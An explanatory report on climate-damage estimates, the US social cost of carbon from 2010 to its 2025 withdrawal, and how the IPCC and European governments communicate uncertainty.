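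Christof Schötz, a researcher in Munich and at the Potsdam Institute itself, separately argued that the original results were not statistically significant once properly corrected for correlation between regions. Regions in the same economic zone tend to boom and slump together, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Schötz also told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant regions. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

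*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They plan to submit a new version for peer review, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had already used the paper to update its climate scenarios, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes.

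### Global instead of local temperature

In the January 2026 version of their paper, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published that year, Bilal and Känzig estimate that a permanent rise of 1 °C in global temperature lowers world output by more than 20%. This is much larger than the 1–3% they found in other researchers' earlier studies.

They get this result by using the temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans, where earlier studies used the temperature of each country. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on ocean temperatures and moisture in the air around the world, so a globally hot year can harm a country even if its own weather is not especially hot. Earlier studies missed this harm because they removed everything that affected all countries in the same year.

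Bilal and Känzig separated the unexpected part of each year's global temperature from the long-run trend and followed output over the next ten years. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise scaled to 1 °C lowered output by 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. The temperature partly fell back over those years, so they calculated that a permanent rise would lower output by 22%. Using local temperatures instead, the same method gave a loss of about 3% for a permanent rise.

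One projection is that if warming reaches 3 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2100, output per person will be 53% lower than it would be without warming after 2024 (95% confidence interval 29% to 77%). This estimate assumes persistent level effects, so its large size does not come from letting damage to growth accumulate.

The main weakness is that there is only one global temperature a year, so the period from 1960 to 2019 provides 60 values, however many countries are in the dataset. A few hot years that happened to come just before recessions could change the estimate a lot. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, left out El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and repeated the analysis on data for 43 countries back to 1860. The estimates stayed similar or became larger. Another weakness is that natural fluctuations in global temperature are typically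 only about a tenth of a degree, so applying the estimate to a change several times larger means assuming that damage grows in proportion.

Bilal and Känzig's result also implies that world output per person would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They say nobody noticed this loss because it came in small steps hidden by ordinary ups and downs in the economy.

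The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, part of a German asset manager, accused Bilal and Känzig of concealing the uncertainty of their main result in the 2024 version of their paper. The 2026 version gives the confidence intervals, which are wide, in its introduction. It puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne, with an interval of $399 to $2,015. The central estimate was $1,056 in June 2024, according to slides by Lazarus (2024), who discussed the paper at a conference, and $1,367 in the November 2024 draft.

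### Pindyck's charge

Estimates of the output lost at 3 °C of warming now range from 3% in DICE to 53% in Bilal and Känzig's projection, a 17-fold difference. The top of the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity is only 1.6 times the bottom.

Pindyck argued in 2013 that damage functions have no basis in economic theory or data. Researchers can use physics to argue about which values of climate sensitivity are likely. Pindyck wrote that modellers of damage instead choose a convenient formula and set its numbers to match common opinion about the damage from 2 to 4 °C of warming. He called using such a formula for 5 °C or more "a completely meaningless exercise". The models therefore cannot estimate the catastrophic outcomes that matter most for policy, but their precise results make people think those outcomes have been estimated.

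Some modellers propose giving the uncertain numbers probability distributions and running a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replies that we learn nothing from this if both the formula and the distributions are arbitrary. For example, a cubic damage function that matches DICE at 3 °C gives a loss of 25% at 6 °C, twice as much as DICE's quadratic function. Varying the quadratic's coefficient would not reveal this difference.

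Greenstone (2021) notes that many researchers see damage estimation as the part of climate economics that has progressed most in the past 10 to 15 years. This progress weakens the claim that there are no data on damages, but mainly for temperatures people have experienced. Pindyck had already acknowledged the research on crops and deaths, but objected that none of it measures what happens in the decades after a 5 °C rise. At 2 to 3 °C, Pindyck thought the arbitrary formulas might not matter much, because economists roughly agreed that the damage would be small. The newer estimates suggest that economists no longer agree on this.

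Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, defend the models because governments have to compare the costs and benefits of rules, and a harm without a number counts as zero. In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards gave no value to lower carbon emissions because published estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that this was arbitrary, since the value was "certainly not zero". In May 2008, the agency proposed a new rule that valued the reductions at $7 a tonne. Damage functions have the same problem, since leaving out a type of damage implicitly values it at zero, as the EPA acknowledges.

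This is a good argument for having a number, but it does not show that any particular damage function is right at 6 °C. Pindyck does not want to count the harm as zero either. In the 2013 paper, Pindyck compares cutting emissions to buying insurance against a catastrophe and rejects waiting until researchers know more. Pindyck would ask economists and climate scientists for plausible catastrophes and their rough probabilities, as analysts did for nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Metcalf and Stock would keep the models and have the government update its estimate regularly as the evidence improves.

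## How US agencies combined models into one social cost of carbon

After the 2008 court ruling, US agencies had to put a value on a tonne of carbon dioxide, and at first each chose its own. The Department of Transportation's fuel economy rule for 2011 cars used $2 for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide, and also tested $80. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20. In 2009 the White House convened twelve departments and offices to agree on common figures. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) sets out their method.

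The group used three existing economic models: Nordhaus's DICE; PAGE, which Chris Hope developed for European decision-makers; and FUND, which Richard Tol developed in the early 1990s. Each covers every step from emissions to damages in dollars, with a much simplified representation of the climate.

### From one extra tonne to 450,000 estimates

Each estimate takes two runs of a model. An analyst first runs it on a scenario for population, income and emissions, and records the damage in every year to 2300. The analyst then runs it again with a small amount of carbon dioxide added in one year, such as 2010. The difference in damage between the runs is the harm from the extra gas.

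Most of this harm comes decades or centuries later, so the analyst discounts it, converting future losses into their value in the year of the emission. At a discount rate of 2.5% a year, $100 of damage a century later counts as $8.50. At 3% it counts as $5.20, and at 5% as 76 cents. The analyst then divides the discounted total by the tonnes of extra gas to get the cost per tonne.

The group gave all three models the same five scenarios, the same probability distribution for climate sensitivity and the same three discount rates (2.5, 3 and 5%). It left everything else, including the carbon cycle and the damage functions, as the models' developers had designed it.

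Three models and five scenarios make 15 combinations. The group calculated 10,000 estimates for each combination at each discount rate, drawing climate sensitivity at random. That makes 150,000 estimates for each rate and 450,000 in all, for a single year of emissions. The group then pooled the 15 sets at each discount rate, weighted them equally, and took the average. The table gives the results for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars.

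| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 6.5 | −1.3 | 4.7 |
| 3% | 28.3 | 29.8 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| 2.5% | 42.2 | 49.3 | 13.6 | 35.1 |

The published values were $5, $21 and $35, with $21 as the central value. They rise for later emissions because an extra tonne does more harm in a world already under strain. The central value for 2050 was $45.

FUND's negative value at a 5% discount rate means the extra tonne does more good than harm. In FUND, carbon dioxide helps crops grow and some regions gain from mild warming. A high discount rate gives most of the weight to the next few decades, when warming is still mild.

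### The fourth number

The group also published a fourth value, $65, which is the 95th percentile of the 150,000 estimates at the 3% rate. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has the same average loss as a certain loss of $10, but many people would pay more than $10 to avoid that risk. The group added the 95th percentile largely because it had not settled how to account for such risk aversion.

The 95th percentile is a crude substitute for measuring how much extra people would pay to avoid a bad outcome, so an official cannot tell from it whether $65 is too cautious or not cautious enough. The percentile also depends on how each developer handled uncertainty. The group ran DICE with every input fixed except climate sensitivity, while PAGE and FUND also drew many of their other parameters at random. Depending on the scenario, the 95th percentile at 3% was $42 to $71 in DICE and $82 to $142 in PAGE.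 If Nordhaus had put ranges on DICE's damage function, the fourth value would probably have been higher, even with no new evidence about the climate.

The average has a weakness too, because a single extreme estimate can shift it. Across all the discount rates, the estimates ran from −$5,192 to $66,116 a tonne. The highest estimate alone raises the average of its own set of 10,000 by about $6.60, and the average of the 150,000 estimates at its discount rate by 44 cents.

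### Are equal weights defensible?

Equal weights would be reasonable if the three models were about equally credible, but the choice of weights matters because FUND's average at a 3% discount rate is only a fifth of the other two. Without FUND, the central value would have been $29 instead of $21. With half the weight on FUND, it would have been about $17.50.

FUND was open to doubt because it included no catastrophic damage and assumed so much adaptation that the largest benefit of cutting emissions was lower spending on air conditioning. But DICE and PAGE also had problems. At 2.5 °C of warming, DICE included a 4% chance of a catastrophe and PAGE a chance near zero. Nobody had a record of past forecasts for scoring the three models. Equal weights are easy to defend as a procedure because they spared officials from choosing a favourite, but they are not evidence that the models are equally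 likely to be right.

Equal weighting is harder to justify for the scenarios. Four of the five described a world with little or no new climate policy, and the fifth described one that stabilised greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 ppm of carbon dioxide. The group considered giving them probabilities but found too little information to do so rigorously, and said it did not want to prejudge what was likely. But averaging them equally also prejudges this, by giving an 80% chance to a world with little or no new climate policy.

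This mattered less than one might expect. The next table averages the three models at 3% for each scenario.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (gigatonnes) | World output in 2100 (trillions of 2005 dollars) | Cost per tonne (2007 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | 60 | 397 | 27.8 |
| MERGE Optimistic | 118 | 268 | 17.4 |
| MESSAGE | 43 | 335 | 21.2 |
| MiniCAM | 81 | 370 | 23.6 |
| 550 ppm | 13 | 338 | 16.7 |

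Emissions in 2100 are nine times as high in MERGE Optimistic as in the 550 ppm scenario, yet the cost per tonne is almost the same. One reason is that each tonne causes nearly the same warming in both. With a quadratic damage function, that warming does more harm in a hotter world, which raises the cost in high-emissions scenarios. But it also does more damage in a larger economy, and MERGE Optimistic has the smallest economy of the five scenarios.

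Using one distribution of climate sensitivity for all three models is easier to justify, because the evidence about sensitivity does not depend on which economist built the model. The group fitted four curves to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, each giving sensitivity a median of 3 °C and a two-thirds chance of being between 2 and 4.5 °C. It chose the curve based on Roe and Baker's feedback formula, partly because its shape came from a theory. That curve's 95th percentile was 7.1 °C, compared with 5.2 to 6.0 °C for the others. The 7.1 °C figure was close to the average of 21 earlier studies, but it is far above 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's current 90% range.

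### Why the discount rates stayed apart

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon kept the discount rates separate because the result depends heavily on them and economists do not agree on the right one. Averaging the three published values would have given about $20, close to the central estimate, and hidden a sevenfold range.

Each rate had its own justification:

- The 3% rate was close to what savers had earned on US government bonds after tax and inflation.
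- The 5% rate was close to the after-tax return on shares. It would be appropriate if climate damage were worst when the economy was doing well, because cutting emissions would then pay off most when people least needed the money.
- The 2.5% rate allowed for uncertainty about future interest rates, and for the ethical objection that higher rates count people born later for too little.

Part of this disagreement is ethical, which is a good reason not to pool the views. Assigning each view a probability would treat a dispute about values as uncertainty about a fact. For example, one official may think that harm to people in 2150 counts as much as harm today, while another thinks governments should follow the rates people accept in markets.

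Future interest rates, however, are a matter of fact, and analysts can average over the uncertainty about them. Suppose the rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Damage of $100 a century from now is then worth either $37 or 76 cents today, for an average of about $19. A single rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint, would give the same value. Uncertainty about the rate therefore gives distant damage more weight, which is how the group arrived at 2.5%.

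### The National Academies' redesign

In 2013 the group moved to newer versions of the three models but kept its scenarios, discount rates and distribution of climate sensitivity. The central value for emissions in 2050 rose from $45 to $71. The whole increase came from changes the developers had made to their models.

The group then asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to review its work. According to the EPA, the Academies' interim report in 2016 advised against another quick update within the same framework. Their final report, in January 2017, proposed that the government replace the three complete models it ran side by side with one chain of four modules, for socio-economic projections, climate, damages and discounting. Specialists in each field would supply its module, and the government would update the estimates about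 every five years.

The old design made it hard to tell why the models disagreed. DICE's average was $22 higher than FUND's at a 3% discount rate, but the two differed in how they modeled the carbon cycle and sea level as well as damages. With separate modules, an analyst can change only one and see how much the result changes. Analysts could also replace the models' climate components, some of which gave temperature paths inconsistent with those of Earth system models.

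The Academies recommended probability distributions for population, income and emissions, and a single emulator for the climate. They also wanted the discount rate to depend on economic growth.

Two months after the final report, President Trump disbanded the group. Agencies then tried to count only damage within US borders, and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 12 cents today. In 2015 the White House budget office, as co-chair of the group, had called 7% inappropriate for effects that span generations. In 2010 the group had estimated, very roughly, that the US bears 7 to 23% of the global cost. Counting only that share would reduce the group's central value for 2020 emissions from $26 to between $2 and $6.

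The EPA's main argument for counting worldwide damage is that every country gains if all do so. The United States produces about 12% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If each country counted only the harm its emissions did at home, nobody would count the harm that the other 88% does to Americans. This argument depends on other countries responding in kind. The EPA cites an analysis in which the rest of the world pledged between 2.4 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for each tonne the United States pledged. Those figures don't measure how much other countries would have pledged anyway.

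President Biden revived the group in January 2021. It returned to its earlier estimates, adjusted for inflation, with a central value of $51 a tonne for 2020 emissions, in 2020 dollars.

### The 2023 estimates

The EPA published its own estimates in November 2023, with a rule on methane from oil and gas production. The estimates followed the Academies' four modules.

It replaced the five scenarios for population, income and emissions with RFF's probabilistic projections to 2300. It modeled the climate with the emulator FaIR, which the Academies had suggested.

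For damages, the EPA kept the equal weighting used in 2010. It gave the same weight to each of Howard and Sterner's meta-analysis and two sector-by-sector functions, one for regions within countries and the other for whole countries.

For discounting, it used a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ is people's preference for having things sooner, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 0.2% and η is 1.2. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as $13.80 today. If growth is only 0.5%, the rate is 0.8% and the same damage counts as $45, because the people who suffer it are poorer than they would be with faster growth.

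With projections as wide as RFF's, a few very rich futures would dominate the average if the discount rate were constant. In the fastest 5% of RFF's futures, income per person grows by at least 2.7% a year. At 2.7% growth and a constant 2% discount rate, a loss of 1% of income in 2300 would count almost seven times as much as a loss of 1% of income in 2020. Under the formula, with the same illustrative numbers, the discount rate at that growth is about 3.4%, so a 1% loss counts for less the later it occurs.

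The EPA set the formula's numbers so that the discount rate starts near 1.5, 2 or 2.5% and declines over time because future interest rates are uncertain. It again kept the results for the three rates separate. The table gives its values in 2020 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Year of emission | Starting rate 2.5% | Starting rate 2% | Starting rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120 | 190 | 340 |
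| 2030 | 140 | 230 | 380 |
| 2050 | 200 | 310 | 480 |
| 2080 | 280 | 410 | 600 |

Interpolating at the 2% discount rate gives about $210 for a tonne emitted in 2024. The table has no 95th-percentile estimate because the EPA built risk aversion into the calculation. Each value is the certain loss that people would consider as bad as facing the uncertain losses.

### Why the cost rose while emissions fell

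The five emissions scenarios used in 2010 averaged about 63 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100. RFF's median projection for that year is 17 gigatonnes, and its 95th percentile is 62. The estimated cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 still rose from $51 to $190, although lower projected emissions should reduce it.

GIVE, a model built under RFF's Social Cost of Carbon Initiative, shows where such an increase comes from. The EPA took its country-level damage module from GIVE, and both use the same projections, version of FaIR and kind of discounting. Across 10,000 draws, GIVE's average social cost of carbon for 2020 emissions is $185 a tonne at a 2% starting discount rate, with a 5 to 95% range of $44 to $413. Its developers started from the 2016 version of DICE and changed it in steps.

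| Step | Cost per tonne (2020 dollars) | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| DICE as published in 2016 | 44 | |
| New projections, climate model and discounting method, at 3% | 59 | 1.34 |
| New damage functions | 80 | 1.36 |
| Starting rate of 2% instead of 3% | 185 | 2.31 |

The last step, lowering the discount rate, accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in dollars. This overstates its role, because it comes last and multiplies the effects of the earlier steps. On a logarithmic scale, where the order of the steps matters less, the lower discount rate accounts for 58% of the increase, the new damage functions for 21%, and the first step for 20%. The first step raised the estimate even though it included lower emissions, because its other changes more than offset their effect.

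The starting rate fell from 3% to 2% mainly because real interest rates had declined for decades. An economist who expects them to return to their old level could accept all the new climate science and still arrive at $80.

| Type of damage in GIVE | Average (dollars per tonne) | 5 to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heat and cold | 90 | 39 to 165 |
| Agriculture | 84 | −23 to 263 |
| Energy for buildings | 9 | 4 to 15 |
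| Sea-level rise | 2 | 0 to 4 |

Air conditioning and heating, which mattered a lot in FUND, contribute only 5% of the total in GIVE. Sea-level rise adds little, partly because GIVE assumes that coastal regions adapt optimally and partly because most of the damage comes late, so discounting shrinks it. The underlying studies for energy and sea level gave no uncertainty for their damage estimates. GIVE's developers could therefore vary only the climate and the economy, which makes the ranges for these two sectors too narrow.

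Replacing GIVE's damage functions with either of two global ones changes the average by between −18% and +11%. The gap between FUND and the other models in 2010 was fivefold, so weighting damage functions equally is now safer. But all of these functions omit some harms, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are complete. The EPA's $190 also doesn't independently confirm GIVE's $185, because the two calculations share most of their parts.

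Economists get a much wider range when they sample more kinds of models. Frances Moore and colleagues combined published estimates with a survey of the researchers who had produced them. Their average was $283 a tonne for 2020 emissions, with a 5 to 95% range of $32 to $874. The top of that range is 27 times the bottom, compared with 9 times in GIVE. GIVE's range comes mostly from uncertain inputs to one chain of modules, while the range from Moore and colleagues also includes disagreement about how to build the chain, such as whether warming damages economic growth.

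### What the reviewers objected to

The EPA published its peer reviewers' comments along with its replies. The reviewers praised the estimates as a large improvement but raised problems that any combination of models would face.

Karen Fisher-Vanden, an environmental economist, pointed out that a modular design accepts only modules of the same structure. This excludes models that capture the feedbacks between links by calculating several links together. The EPA replied that researchers could add components that connect the modules. These could handle simple feedbacks, such as damage that slows economic growth, but the design would still exclude a model that joins the links in an entirely different way.

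Fisher-Vanden also objected that the omissions could make the estimates too high or too low. The EPA answered that the true cost was probably higher than estimated, and expanded its list of missing harms, which includes most effects of changing rainfall, extreme weather and tipping points. The length of the list supports the EPA's view but cannot settle the question, because people in a much richer world may find ways to adapt that no present study has measured.

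Fisher-Vanden also noted that some members of the Academies' committee had gone on to produce the new estimates, and that a different group might have chosen a different approach. Public commenters felt that researchers with relevant expertise had been shut out. The EPA pointed to its public comment periods and its review of the published literature. Those steps let outsiders criticise the choices, but a second team working independently would have shown how much the estimates depended on who made the choices. The three models used in 2010 came from different developers, and the modular design lost some of that diversity.

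Catherine Kling, another economist on the panel, questioned the draft's description of its estimates as "conservative". An agency that compares costs with benefits needs the average harm, so deliberately choosing a low figure would bias the comparison. The EPA removed the word and agreed that it should not aim for a lower bound. It said that where its choices led to an underestimate, it lacked the evidence for an alternative.

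### The end of the policy

In January 2025, at the start of his second term, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its guidance. His administration then withdrew the rules that had relied on the group's estimates. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. That finding had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

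The EPA estimated that repealing the vehicle standards would save Americans money. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) put the cost of the repeal at more than $700 billion over the next 25 years.

By October 2026 the EPA had also repealed part of the carbon standards for fossil-fuel power plants, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a notice from GAO, Congress's auditor. *Cruel Disregard for People's Health*, a statement by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the agency has proposed giving up its authority over greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants. Late that month, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane from oil and gas production, according to Zycher's *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (2026). The EPA had published its 2023 estimates for that methane rule.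 Canada had adopted the draft version of those estimates for its own departments in April 2023.

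## Communicating uncertainty to policymakers

The US agencies gave officials a few dollar figures for a tonne of carbon dioxide, but the IPCC reports many kinds of findings, some based on thermometer records and others on a handful of models. Its readers need to know how far to trust each one. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales for this, one for likelihood and one for confidence, and the IPCC still used both in 2021.

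### Likelihood and confidence

The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few other terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is also "likely". But the rules call for the most informative wording, so "likely" suggests that the authors could not justify "very likely".

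Confidence describes how good the evidence is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings, without a formula, into one of five confidence levels from very low to very high. These levels are not probabilities.

The scale authors may use depends on how much they know about a quantity. If they barely understand the process behind it, they report only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they can usually add a level of confidence. They can state the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence out. Readers can therefore infer from a likelihood given alone that the evidence is good. Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

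Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

### Decoding a sentence from 2021

The IPCC's 2021 report gives a best estimate of 1.07 °C for human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a "likely range" of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. Corrales Comment (2021), a local newspaper in New Mexico, reprinted the report's sentence word for word.

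"Likely" means there is at least a 66% chance that the true figure is in the range, so there could be up to a one in three chance that it is outside. The sentence has no confidence level, which under the rules means that confidence is high or very high.

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) also gives the total warming by 2011–2020, from all causes, as 1.09 [0.95 to 1.20] °C. Square brackets mark a 90% range, according to a footnote in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. The range for human-caused warming looks twice as wide, but it is a "likely" range, not a 90% range. If "likely" meant exactly 66% and the errors followed a bell curve, the 90% range for human-caused warming would be about 0.6 to 1.5 °C, more than three times as wide as the range for total warming.

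Other findings have only a confidence level. The IPCC has high confidence that the world has warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the last 2,000 years. A reader can't convert "high confidence" into a probability that the world warmed faster in some earlier period.

### What readers think "very likely" means

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how people interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability its authors meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of terms. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside the term in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

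| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without numbers in the text | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding numbers to the sentences cut the share of answers outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Giving readers a table of the terms helped less.

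Some of the errors at the low end may come from double negatives. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get enough that used "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and some of them became double negatives. One stated that it was very unlikely that heatwaves would not become more frequent.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014, with 25 samples in 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of answers within the IPCC's range from about 19% to 37% for "very likely", and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely", but about two-thirds of answers were still outside the range. The numbers also made the terms' meanings more similar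 across languages. This matters because, in another study, *Lost in translation*, Chinese readers strayed much further from the IPCC's scale than British readers did.

The best-known result from this research probably understates how well the typical reader understands the IPCC's terms. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people's mean estimate for "very likely" was 62%. A minority of people who misread the question or answered 50% would pull the mean towards the middle, and the median in Illinois was 86%. Even so, the misreading affects the IPCC's most quoted finding. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that people were causing global warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and many readers probably missed how much stronger the claim had become.

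Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its terms to match everyday usage. About 40% of British and Australian answers fell within ranges based on what American readers said the words meant to them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges. Part of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider and so easier to hit. Widening the range for "very likely" would also make the term less informative, a drawback that printing the numbers avoids.

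IPCC authors disagreed about the 2014 results. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, quote one who urged the IPCC to consider the results carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change because, he said, policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood. People tend to assume that everyone understands such words as they do, so officials who misread a term would have no reason to object. In 2021 the IPCC kept the scale and again explained the percentages in a footnote.

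### Model ranges and real-world probabilities

A reader who understands "90%" still needs to know whether it describes the real climate or a set of model runs. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, argue that the share of runs with some result is not the probability of that result in the real climate. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened. Climate modellers can't do the same, because they simulate conditions that nobody has observed and replace each model long before the date it projects.

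The frequencies also depend on arbitrary choices. Stainforth and colleagues give the example of ice falling through clouds, which a modeller can describe by its speed or by how long it stays in the cloud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speed is between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely, the ice falls more slowly than 1 metre per second in a third of the runs. The modeller could instead vary the time the ice takes to fall one metre, which for these speeds is between 0.5 and 2 seconds. If every time is equally likely, the ice falls more slowly than 1 metre per second in two-thirds of the runs, although the physics is the same.

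Stainforth and colleagues would therefore report only the range of results. Across 408 versions of one model, doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rain and snow around the Mediterranean by anything from −28% to +20%. They call a range like this a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty", because testing more versions would probably widen it. Their criticism is weaker for global temperature, where simpler methods give similar results. It is strongest for local rainfall, which planners often need most. (Philosophers of science have a related dispute over whether ensembles can give probabilities at all.)

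Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use "model-land" for an imaginary world in which the model is perfect. Anyone who presents model frequencies as real probabilities assumes that this is the real world. In model-land, an event that the model cannot simulate has no chance of happening. Many central banks used economic models without a financial sector, so those models could not simulate a banking collapse like the one in 2007–2008. Thompson and Smith call such events "Big Surprises" and want every model-based forecast to include an estimate of how likely one is.

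### Lowering the probability of a range

The IPCC's 2013 report is a good example of how to communicate doubts about models to policymakers. It gave global temperature in 2100 only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the models' central 90% range, so it kept the range but called it "likely". This is equivalent to accepting the models' 90% but allowing a chance of about one in four that they are so wrong that the outcome is certain to fall outside the range.

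Suppose the models' 90% range for warming is 2.0 to 4.0 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true probability of that range is 66%, the chance of more than 4.0 °C rises from 5% to 17%, and the 90% range becomes 1.3 to 4.7 °C. Calling a 90% range "likely" therefore has the same effect as making it about 1.7 times as wide. The IPCC treated its range for TCRE the same way.

Calling the models' range only "likely" is much better than taking the models at face value, but the two-thirds probability is itself a judgment, made by scientists who had worked on the models. Nobody can check it against a record of past projections for 2100. It also allows for errors equally in both directions, whereas the sixth-round models mostly erred by projecting too much warming. And a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell how much of the doubt comes from distrust of the models.

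### Storylines

Another response is to describe one physically consistent course of events in detail without giving its probability. Climate scientists call this a storyline. Stainforth and colleagues similarly value single model runs as "what if" cases that people can learn from without knowing how likely they are.

For example, suppose a storm once dropped 200 millimetres of rain on a valley in two days, and the town's flood walls barely held. A modeller simulates the same storm, with the same winds, in a world 2 °C warmer. Air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the rain might increase by about 14%, to 228 millimetres. In a river model, that much rain sends water over the walls and floods the town's hospital.

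Unlike an average over many models, the storyline shows the town's engineers which part of their defences fails first. It also lets scientists state their confidence separately for each step. They may be very sure that warmer air makes the storm wetter but have little idea whether such storms will become more common. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend considering separate confidence statements for findings that depend on other findings, especially if the consequences would be severe.

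The main objection to storylines is that they invite cherry-picking. Somebody has to choose the storm, and a campaigner could choose a terrifying one while a developer chooses one that the walls survive, and both simulations could be physically sound. The town also can't tell from a storyline whether higher walls are worth the money, because that depends on how often the flood would happen. People who aren't given the odds may assume their own, as many did when they treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

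Modellers can reduce the problem by setting a rule in advance for choosing the event, such as always using the worst storm on record. Including a case in which the defences hold also helps. The choice of rule is still a judgment, but others can see it and object.

### What European governments disclose

Much of this uncertainty never reaches the people who have to plan for climate change. In *The communication of physical science uncertainty in European National Adaptation Strategies*, Lorenz, Dessai and colleagues (2013) examined the ten national strategies available in English by June 2012. They scored each from 0 to 2 on whether it gave numbers, gave ranges, named its sources and models, and covered the different links of the cascade.

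| Source of uncertainty | Strategies that mention it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Future society | 3 |
| Emissions | 8 |
| Climate models | 8 |
| Regional scenarios | 2 |
| Impact models | 2 |
| Local impacts | 4 |

Most strategies mention emissions and climate models as sources of uncertainty, probably because researchers seem closer to quantifying them. Few mention future society, which drives emissions, or the regional scenarios from which local planners get their figures. Lorenz and colleagues warn that these omissions could create false certainty and direct attention to the wrong sources of uncertainty.

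Finland scored highest overall with 2, followed by Germany with 1.75. England scored 0.25 and the Netherlands 0. The Dutch strategy mentions uncertainty more often than most, but it doesn't give ranges or explain where the uncertainty comes from. Rounding makes the scores rough. France got 1 point and Denmark 0 for covering the cascade, although France's total for that category was only one mark higher. The scores also measure how much a strategy discloses, not whether its planning is sound.

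England's low score is surprising because the UK had published probabilistic climate projections in 2009. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that political culture matters. In Germany, parliamentary commissions of scientists, politicians, industry and campaign groups agreed on the science early in the debate and treated uncertainty as a reason to act. British officials preferred to base policy on observed evidence and may have been less comfortable with model projections. Lorenz and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and two countries are too few to test the explanation.

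## Starting from the decision instead of the scenario

A planner who follows the chain from emissions down to one town ends up with a wide range of local impacts and little help in choosing what to build. The planner can instead start with how a reservoir or sea wall would fail, work out which climates would make it fail, and then ask how plausible those climates are. Climate researchers call this the bottom-up approach and the usual one top-down.

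Both approaches use climate models. A top-down study uses them to estimate what the future climate will be, which has endless possible answers, while a bottom-up study uses them only to judge whether the climates that call for action are more likely than the ones that don't.
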